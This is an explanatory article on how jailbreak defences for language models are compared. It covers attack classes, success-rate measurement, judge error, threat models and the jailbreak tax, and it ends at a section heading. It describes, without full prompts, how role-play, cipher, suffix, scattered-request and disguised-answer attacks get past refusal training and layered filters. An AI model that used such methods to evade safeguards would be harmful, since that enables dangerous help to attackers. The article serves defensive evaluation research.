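# Comparing jailbreak defences: which attacks each one stops and which new ones it opens

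## What a comparison of jailbreak defences has to show

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets an AI model to produce content its developer meant to block, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or code for breaking into a server. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse such requests and add further checks around them. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character without rules, and later ones in which a second AI model writes and rewrites the prompt until something works. A defence is anything a developer adds to stop jailbreaks. When a developer replaces one defence with another, some attacks stop working, others still work, and occasionally one that used to fail now succeeds.

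Developers worry most about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help with such a weapon only if it answers reliably, in correct detail, and on the vast majority of the questions along the way. On this view, a safeguard's failure on an isolated question does less damage than a reusable jailbreak that gets answers across the whole subject. Jailbreaks also matter commercially, because they bypass the safeguards that companies need in order to release more capable models. Anthropic's announcement of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that company policy allows the release of such models as long as safeguards reduce the risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6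 System Card* (2026) similarly says that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of models that the company rates as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

### Hazard and attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, which is the kind of harm a request could lead to, from the attack, which is the mechanism that gets the model to comply. Someone who wants a recipe for a poison can give the question to a character in a novel, write it in code, or break it into a dozen innocent-looking questions. These are three different attacks with the same hazard. The same attack can also be used for different hazards, as when the character in the novel asks for a hateful leaflet instead.

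Xu and colleagues put this into symbols. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P*, which the model would refuse, and applies an attack, the transformation *T*, to get the jailbreak prompt *T*(*P*). The model answers, and a judge (another model, a classifier or a person) decides whether the answer fulfils *P*. The judge compares the answer with *P*, not *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

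A test has to vary both the subject of the request and the attack mechanism. Maple and colleagues put plain and disguised versions of the same requests to eight models. Plain requests about violent crime drew an unsafe answer 1.56% of the time, and disguised ones 16.67%. For sexual content, disguising the requests slightly lowered the rate, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Results also varied by mechanism. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while the rates for encoding tricks and several other mechanisms were between 12.0% and 14.9%. When the team checked the study's judge against human labels, they found that it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers, so the differences between the rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

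Attacks that share a mechanism form an attack class. Researchers have not agreed on where one class ends and the next begins. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, Maple and colleagues into eight categories with seventeen narrower mechanisms inside them, so a claim about "role-play attacks" means little without the scheme behind it. The usual measure for a class, or for a whole suite of attacks, is the attack success rate:

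attack success rate = attempts that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attempts

Maple and colleagues point out that studies also differ in what they count in the numerator. Some count any answer that is not a refusal, while others count only answers that carry out the harmful task.

### The main kinds of defence

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a successor, introduced with GPT-5, that penalises unsafe answers and rewards helpful safe ones instead of teaching the model to choose between full compliance and refusal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) judge current training methods too weak to stop attackers on their own, which is why the company also monitors what users ask.

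Input and output filters are separate from the model they protect. An input filter reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output filter reads the answer and can cut it off partway through. Sharma and colleagues use language models as filters, trained on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A much cruder filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and rejects prompts that contain gibberish.

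Other classifiers, called probes, read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word or word fragment. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text, with the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records. Earlier probes usually did worse than text-reading classifiers, but this one was trained on more than a million labelled passages.

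Perturbation and rewriting defences change the prompt before the model answers it. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, gets the model's answer to each one and follows the majority. Related methods paraphrase or summarise the prompt. All of these defences rely on the attack failing when its exact wording changes.

After each turn, a conversation monitor checks the whole conversation so far and either stops it or lets it continue. It is meant to catch attackers who spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*. The monitor they built flagged only about 12% of the conversations in which such an attack succeeded. It was one version of the idea, and they chose its stopping rule themselves.

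Every one of these defences assumes something about what an attack looks like, and attackers can violate that assumption. The result of a test depends heavily on how hard they try. Static attacks are written in advance and stay the same whatever the defence, while adaptive attacks are designed or adjusted for the defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

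Attackers most want a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues say it must work on the "vast majority" of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the sequel from the same company, refers to a majority, though its main result concerns attacks that get answers to all eight test questions. When a paper reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, the meaning therefore depends on how many questions one strategy had to get answered and in how much detail.

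### The same average with opposite weaknesses

Suppose a team tries two defences against the same 200 jailbreak attempts. Half are role-play attacks, and half are suffix attacks, in which a computer search finds a string of odd characters to add to the end of the request.

| | Suffix attacks that succeed (of 100) | Role-play attacks that succeed (of 100) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2 | 58 | 30% |
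| Defence B | 58 | 2 | 30% |

A and B have the same average, but a team that replaced A with B would have let in at least 56 suffix attempts that A stopped. These are newly broken cases, meaning attempts that failed against the old system and succeed against the new one. B would also have stopped at least 56 role-play attempts that A let in, so the two changes cancel out in the average.

The tie also depends on the mix of attacks in the suite. With 150 suffix attempts and 50 role-play attempts, and the same success rate within each class, attacks would succeed 16% of the time against A and 44% against B. If the proportions were reversed, B would win by the same margin. *AlcaTRAz (2026)*, which also proposes a defence, criticises real benchmarks because their averages mix the quality of the defence with the testers' choice of attacks.

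Real defences can be just as lopsided. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable text. It stopped all 100 prompts that carried a machine-made suffix and none of 100 prompts in fluent English. A classifier that judged meaning stopped between 96% and 98% of each set. Whole models are uneven too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks under one set-up. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, they succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time.

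Breaking the average down by class of attack helps, but results can also vary within a class. Most attacks have settings, such as how many worked examples of a code the attacker shows the model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough (2026)* reports that the best single setting of an attack failed on some harmful requests that succeeded with other settings. A developer who blocks only the published version of an attack may leave similar versions working.

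### When a defence seems to open a new attack

People say that a defence "opened" a new attack when they mean one of three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that a defence has made an old attack easier, a tester has to run the same attempts on the same version of the model with the defence on and off, keep the judge and the attacker's effort equal, and repeat the runs often enough to rule out luck. Pratap and colleagues come fairly close to this. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, without tuning them to any defence. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 of them with no added defence and with 38 behind SmoothLLM. A standard test puts the chance of so large a gap arising by luck at about 3%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rise was the largest among 30 combinations of model and defence. A perplexity filter either blocks a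 prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it cannot make a model more compliant, but in the same study Google's Gemma 4 went from 0% without a defence to 5% behind one. Variation between runs or in the judge's verdicts probably explains that rise, and it may explain part of Phi-4's.

Unequal attack effort can produce the same illusion. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a model with a safety reminder in its instructions and 74% of the time against the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not conclude that the reminder did harm, because the defended model faced more attack effort. Their search against each defence started with prompts from the search against the bare model and improved them further.

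An attack that seems new may also have worked against the older system without anyone noticing, which testers can check by replaying it there. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their first classifiers after release and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and have the model put them together, or they could have the model answer in veiled language that looked innocent to a filter reading the answer without the question. If testers had found these attacks only after the next version was out, they might easily have blamed that version. A replay needs an exact copy of the old system, which testers may not have. OpenAI, for example, warns that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it first published.

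The remaining possibility is that attackers invented the method in response to the defence. Replaying the attack on the old system cannot settle this, since a new invention may well work there too. Settling it takes dated records of who devised the attack, what they knew about the defence, and whether anyone had used it before. It also matters whether people had searched the old system as hard, because a new round of testing will find new attacks on almost any system. Disguising the answer looks like a response to output filters, since it gains an attacker nothing when no filter reads the answer, and attacks that use it can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A method that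 was invented in response to filters may still be only a late discovery when the comparison is with last year's filter, so anyone who claims an attack is new has to name the system it is new against.

Determined attackers can also break a defence that doesn't make any new attacks possible. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that consist of extra instructions to the model, and saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the instructions and the types that worked without them.

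### Better than the old version, better than rivals, good enough

A safety team usually wants to know whether a new version resists jailbreaks better than the one it replaces. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that it reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they still fail. These reruns show whether an old vulnerability has returned, but they miss attacks that failed on every earlier model and work on the new one, because nobody would have recorded them as jailbreaks. The team therefore also has to keep its failed attempts and try them again.

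It is harder to show that the system beats its rivals, because they all have to be tested with the same requests, attacks and judge. Even then, there may be no overall winner. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks (2026)* notes that earlier comparisons consistently found no defence that was best against everything. In its own paper, AlcaTRAz was the best defence in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack, and another defence did better in the rest.

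A system can win both comparisons and still not be good enough to release. The team should set a limit on successful attacks before it sees the results, and the limit should be stricter for nerve agents than for rude jokes. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which still leaves about 440 successes. The system may be safe enough if these are scattered fragments, but it probably isn't if many of them come from one method that anyone can reuse. The team also has to limit how often the system refuses harmless requests because, in OpenAI's words, "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

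## Choosing the attacks and grading the answers

Two teams can test the same defence and report very different attack success rates, because one gave the attacker a single try and the other gave hundreds, or because one counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. A developer comparing an old version with a new one has to make these choices in advance and apply them to both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the problem to a drug trial, where a new drug isn't shown to be better if more of its patients are alive after two years than the old drug's patients are after three.

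Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, whereas the older attack had a single try. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on about 98% of requests (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about fifty tries but under a slightly different judge. Much of the apparent success of jailbreak attacks may therefore come from repeated tries, so a test needs a control in which the plain request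 gets as many tries as the disguised one.

To avoid such mismatches, they ask testers to write down what counts as a success, which harmful requests the attacker is likely to make, and what the attacker can do. The success rate then estimates the chance that this attacker succeeds with a request of this sort.

### The attacker and the harmful requests

A threat model sets out what the attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker sends one text message and reads one answer, without access to the model's internals or its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. That excludes long conversations, images and AI agents that use tools. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI, assumes a more powerful attacker, who can also write the system prompt, invent earlier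 turns of the conversation and forge the output of tools. Those powers are realistic for a customer who reaches the model through a programming interface, but not for someone typing into a chat app. A developer that sells the model both ways needs to test it against both kinds of attacker.

Researchers must next choose what the attacker asks for. Most later work follows the pattern set by two benchmarks from 2024. HarmBench gave researchers a common set of harmful requests and a trained classifier to grade the answers, so they could compare attacks and models on equal terms. JailbreakBench also fixed the threat models and test settings, and required researchers to publish their attack prompts so others could repeat the work.

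For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, the same industry consortium's general safety benchmark. They tested the prompts on twelve models and kept those that at least two answered unsafely. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely, and took the top 75 for each of eleven hazards. From each list, two people picked 24 short, direct requests that attacks could easily disguise. The rest of the benchmark builds on the resulting 264 seed prompts.

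The screening removes requests that hardly any model will answer and favours those that most models refuse, so a jailbreak has some refusals to overcome. The seeds are therefore not a random sample of what people ask within each hazard. The rates describe these 264 requests, and another selection could give quite different rates.

The requests used to test a defence also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study by Chu and colleagues in which models complied with between 31% and 52% of supposedly harmful requests without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed ten requests about political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly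 be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. On a test set like this, a defence scores worse when it lets the model answer harmless requests.

Timm and colleagues took more care over this. Their 360 requests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and the other half state a harmful aim openly. Two outside experts rated each request in the first half for whether it made scientific sense, whether it mainly served harmful ends and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. They disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge. The team then sent all 360 requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least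 once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. So when one of these models answers a disguised version, the disguise is almost certainly the reason.

### Attack classes, combinations and conversations

MLCommons's rules classify each attack by its dominant mechanism, so that different teams will put the same attack in the same category. Maple and colleagues took twelve attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each of the eight categories. They dropped the only attack in "content framing and deception" from the analysis after finding a problem with how their judge handled it. That left eleven attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories have only one attack. A low success rate in one of those categories may only mean that the testers chose a weak example.

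Classifying each attack by its main mechanism also hides combinations, which attackers often use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 jailbreaks collected at Anthropic. Twenty came from expert red-teamers at government institutes or from the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Fourteen of those twenty combine two or more mechanisms, for example a cipher, an invented character and an instruction to disguise the answer. The other eight came from papers and public posts, and only three of them combine mechanisms.

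Combining attacks can help an attacker because each layer of a defence checks for something different. A request written in cipher may pass an input filter, but the model may then decode it and refuse. A role-play prompt that would work on the model may trigger the filter. A test suite that tries these attacks one at a time will record two successes for the defence, even though the two combined might get through.

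Timm and colleagues therefore build their attacks from parts: 23 strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or planted examples of the model complying, 17 ways of transforming the text or converting it to another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These allow more than 100 million combinations, far too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. The expert's set produced far more universal jailbreaks than the random one. Both sets cover the 23 strategies evenly, so that the expert couldn't use all 500 attacks to refine one favourite.

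A suite also needs attacks that unfold over several messages. If every test is one message long, removing a good conversation monitor may not lower a system's score. The MLCommons benchmark has no multi-message attacks yet. FAR.AI's follow-ups are only a partial substitute because the attacker sends a fixed message whatever the model has replied, whereas a person would choose the next question based on the reply.

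### Why copied prompts understate the risk

Timm and colleagues write most of the prompts for each attack class themselves, using mechanisms from public jailbreaks. Copying prompts from the internet would be easiest, but they expect providers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely.

Suppose a developer trains a new filter on a collection of well-known role-play prompts, then tests the old and new versions on the same collection. The new version will look much better even if the filter has learned only the wording, and an attacker who tells the same story in other words will still get through. To find out whether the filter recognises role-play attacks in general, the developer has to test it on role-plays that were not in the collection.

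Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of the difference when they ran their 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests against the classifier that Anthropic was using at the time. Most almost never got past it, although many came from people who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program searches for a string of text that gets past the filter, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had tuned this attack against Anthropic's classifiers, a few of the older jailbreaks still got through more than half the time, and some of the blocked ones may never have worked well. Still, a tester who had only the blocked prompts would have thought the classifier was very hard to evade.

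An old prompt can also fail for reasons other than patches. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They point out that newer models may be less susceptible, that an attack tuned on one model often works less well on others, and that earlier researchers sometimes used a looser definition of success.

### Choosing variants without favouring one system

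Most attacks have settings that the evaluator must choose. Maple and colleagues tried each attack's documented settings against three models, using about 15 requests that they kept out of the main test, and chose the settings that succeeded most often. This is a fairer test of each attack than using the default settings from the original paper. But it still tests only one version of each attack, and other settings can succeed on requests where the best one fails.

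Models that testers use to tune an attack are at a disadvantage when they are later tested themselves. One of the three models used for tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, also helped generate the prompts for one attack and was among the eight systems tested. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after collecting the answers, and warn that it may make Qwen look weaker than it is.

The same bias can easily affect a comparison of defences, where it would favour the new version. Developers usually have a stock of attacks that people found by probing the old system. Those attacks fit the old system's weaknesses, so the new system can seem stronger without being stronger. A developer can correct for this by tuning attacks on both versions with equal effort, or by tuning them on unrelated models.

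### What to hold out and what to keep secret

A held-out test uses material that the developer did not see while building the defence. Held-out requests show whether the defence still blocks a known attack when the request covers a new subject. To test the defence against unfamiliar attacks, the testers should also hold out some whole attack mechanisms. If the developer trained its filter on role-play and ciphers, for instance, the testers might reserve attacks that hide the request in computer code.

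Testers also need held-out requests to check their own results, because anyone who tries enough attacks will find some that succeed by luck. Timm and colleagues first tried all 1,500 combinations on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 19% chance of passing that screen. The team then tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again required success on at least half, a test the same attack would pass only about 3% of the time.

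Publishing a suite makes it easier to check, but it lets developers train on the prompts and adjust a model's answers to score well with a public judge. It also gives attackers a collection of working jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues publish the classification, the grading rules, the stages of the judge and its error rates. They withhold the names of the attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the models that make up the judge. Authorised auditors can see the withheld material, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. However, the 264 seeds come from the public part of AILuminate, so developers may have trained on them. The consortium plans to draw future seeds from the private part.

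The team also withholds each system's results for individual hazards, because it cannot yet reliably estimate their margin of error. Outsiders therefore cannot see which model is weak against which hazard, which someone choosing between two models would want to know. A company testing successive versions of its own system can see these results, and only has to keep the held-out attacks away from the people who train the defence.

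### The Resilience Gap

Because the MLCommons benchmark pairs each plain seed prompt with disguised versions of it and keeps the settings the same, a change in the answers should come from the disguise. Maple and colleagues summarise the change as the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to disguised prompts

They tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Overall, unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise was about 21 points for the three small models, from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba. That implies an average change of roughly zero for the five large ones, so the overall figure isn't typical of either group.

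The attacks also narrowed the differences between hazards. Plain prompts drew unsafe answers at very different rates from one hazard to another, but under attack every hazard's rate was between 14.78% and 22.66%. Rates tended to rise most for the requests that models had refused most reliably. For weapons of mass destruction, the rate went from 3.65% to 17.85%. However, the plain-prompt rates are based on only 192 answers per hazard (24 seeds across eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crime represents three unsafe answers.

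Three of the large models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This could be real robustness, if the model recognised the harmful request inside the disguise and refused it. The model may instead have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for, in which case it would also refuse a harmless question disguised the same way. It may have failed to understand the disguised request and produced something harmless by accident. Or it may have given a harmful answer in a code or an odd format that the judge could not read. Maple and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart with their data.

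The team's choice of seeds may also have contributed. Every seed's plain form had already drawn an unsafe verdict from at least two of twelve models, so the plain wordings were known to work at least occasionally. The team did not select the disguised versions this way. A request that no model ever answers in plain form could not have produced a negative gap.

A tester can separate most of these explanations by putting harmless questions with known answers into the same jailbreaks. If the model refuses them, it is responding to the jailbreak's format rather than to harmful content. If it answers them wrongly, it probably failed to interpret the disguised questions, and a more capable successor may well interpret harmful ones correctly and comply. If it answers them correctly but refuses the harmful requests, there is much stronger evidence that it is robust. People should also read a sample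 of the answers that the judge marked as safe.

The gap measures how much jailbreaks raise the rate of unsafe answers, not how safe a model is. A model that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero, while one that goes from 1% to 6% has a gap of five points but is much safer. A new version with a smaller gap may therefore just be worse at refusing harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Gaps from different suites are also not comparable. The benchmark's gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier edition to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed.

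### Refusals, approval and useful help

The simplest way to grade an answer is to look for a refusal, and early automated tests often searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method can miss a harmful answer that apologises before giving full instructions, and it can count an answer as harmful when it begins with "Sure" but says nothing that helps. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, therefore also scored how specific and convincing an answer was.

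Maple and colleagues give each answer two marks from 0 to 2. The first measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, from condemning it to endorsing it or complying as if the request were routine. The second measures how much practical help the answer gives, from none, through common knowledge, to usable instructions. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, whether it condemns a crime but explains how to commit it or praises the crime without giving any useful detail.

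FAR.AI's grading is narrower. Three automated evaluators, all using the small model GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1. The first scores how fully the answer complies, the second how well it addresses the original request, and the third how much of a list of expected harmful content it contains. The list comes from answers that a jailbroken DeepSeek model gave to the same request. Timm and colleagues count a success only when the first two scores reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5. The third threshold is lower because an answer can be dangerous without covering everything on the list.

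Approval without instructions would therefore count as a successful attack for MLCommons and a failed one for FAR.AI. Both rules are reasonable, because hateful text is harmful in itself, while a weapon recipe has to be usable to do harm. A developer that reports one success rate across hate speech and weapons is combining results that measure different things. If it changes the grading rule or a threshold between versions, it can't tell how much of the change in the rate came from the defence.

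Neither method checks whether the instructions would work. A rubric shows whether an answer contains the expected kinds of detail, but those details could be wrong, and the DeepSeek answers the rubric is based on may also contain mistakes.

### How much the judge gets wrong

People have to check an automated judge on the kind of answers it will grade. Timm and colleagues had five of their red-teamers label 600 answers. Two-thirds came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between apparent successes and failures, and the rest were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When two people labelled the same answer, they usually agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80).

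The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. It missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. Its miss rate was highest in biology, at a third, compared with 11.4% in cyber. A judge with these error rates undercounts jailbreaks, so a finding that an attack worked is more trustworthy than a finding that it failed.

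The true error rates may be somewhat higher. The team rechecked the 84 answers on which people and judge disagreed, without showing the reviewers who had given which label, and changed 18 labels in the judge's favour. It did not recheck the answers on which they had agreed, so the review could only lower the error rates, because it could not uncover mistakes that the person and the judge both made. The sample also contained no real jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it is unknown how often the judge misses successes against the two most resistant models in the sample, where a missed success would matter most.

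Other judges do far worse on difficult answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four open models. On a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. These judges would score better on a full set of answers, but the difficult answers decide an attack's success rate.

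Repeated tries make false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who gets 100 harmless answers has a 90% chance of at least one false success. Real mistakes are not independent, but the effect still appears in practice. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

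### How judge error can reverse a ranking

Testers often assume that a judge's mistakes cancel out when it grades two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues show when this is true. Call the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises its catch rate, and the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags its false-alarm rate. Then, on average:

reported success rate = catch rate × true success rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true success rate)

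If the judge's two error rates are the same for both systems, the measured difference between the systems is smaller than the true one, but their order stays the same. With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a true difference of 10 points would show up as about 7.4. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can change. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows the error rates behind these figures and adds a case in which B is actually the safer system.

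| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| System B, as weak as A | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| System B, safer than A | 90% | 30% | 40% | 54% |

In the last row, attacks succeed less often against B than against A, but B appears eight points worse. The true success rate of attacks against B would have to fall below about 27% for B to look better than A.

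A new defence can easily change how often the judge errs. Suppose the old version refuses in one line, while the new one gives a long, safe answer on the same subject. The judge may mistake some of the long answers for help, which would make the new version look weaker than it is. Other defences could have the opposite effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions one, Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe requests, and suggests that this might confuse judges further. The paper tested no defences, so the size of the effect is unknown.

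The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each version, work out the judge's two rates for each, and then solve the equation for the true success rate:

true success rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the last row of the table, this gives (54 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 40%. The correction depends on the labels coming from the answers under study, because a judge's error rates can differ between sets of answers. In its calibration test, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At that rate, it would flag more than a third of a perfectly safe model's answers. The benchmark reports only 11.08% and 18.65% of answers as unsafe, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms there than in the calibration test.

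The calibration answers came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve models, and did not include two attacks that the team added later. They were probably harder to grade than typical benchmark answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88, but one person labelled the other 819. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human labels and a new judge for the next edition. Until then, nobody can say how much of the 7.57-point gap comes from the judge, particularly because disguised answers are harder to grade than plain ones.

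### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a poor answer, because it has to spend effort on decoding a cipher or staying in character, or because the disguise has garbled the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a way to measure it:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

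Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. Measuring accuracy on weapon recipes would require experts and a version of the model without safeguards. The team instead trained or instructed models to refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, then jailbroke them. These questions have known answers, so anyone can check the results.

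They also reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug smuggling, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse most of them. The strange wording might also have confused the model, so they wrote a second version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely across the eight attacks. Showing the model many examples of compliance barely reduced its accuracy, while attacks in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The worst attack cut the share of school problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved from about 94% to roughly 8%. On the reworded problems, two of these rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and the tax went as high as 26%. An attack's success rate gave little indication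 of how much it reduced accuracy. A suite that counts only compliance would therefore rate a jailbreak that produces useless answers as highly as one that produces dangerous ones.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreak tax is lower for better models. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax stayed about the same for most attacks. If this held generally, it would be somewhat reassuring for developers, because attackers' answers would get worse as they needed more elaborate disguises.

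A year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for Anthropic's models. They put harmless biology questions from five benchmarks into their 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with no limit on its reasoning. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus's accuracy by only 2%, probably because it adds text before the question without changing the question.

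The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study use ciphers, which more capable models are better at reading. On one set of difficult science questions, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not, and that accuracy rose with decoding success. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in the 2025 study had another model rewrite the prompt. If a rewrite loses a number or changes the question, even a very capable model cannot recover the original. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question intact, but it may not always have done so. The later study avoided this problem by using fixed templates.

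Zhu and colleagues asked questions that the models would have answered anyway, so they measured how much the disguise degrades answers, not how much overcoming a refusal does. They tested only one company's models in one field, and the company's current filters block most of their jailbreaks. Their results are still the better evidence for the strongest models, and the researchers recommend that developers stop counting on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

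Jailbreaks still lower performance somewhat when the task requires reasoning. On average across all the models, they lowered it by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Longer jailbreaks also tended to lower it more. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 carried out a biology task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average. A new defence that forces attackers to use longer jailbreaks could therefore reduce the harm they do with agents, even if it blocks no more attacks than the old one. To find out, the developer would have to measure the quality of the answers that get through each defence on the tasks that worry it most.

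## Counting solved classes and newly broken cases

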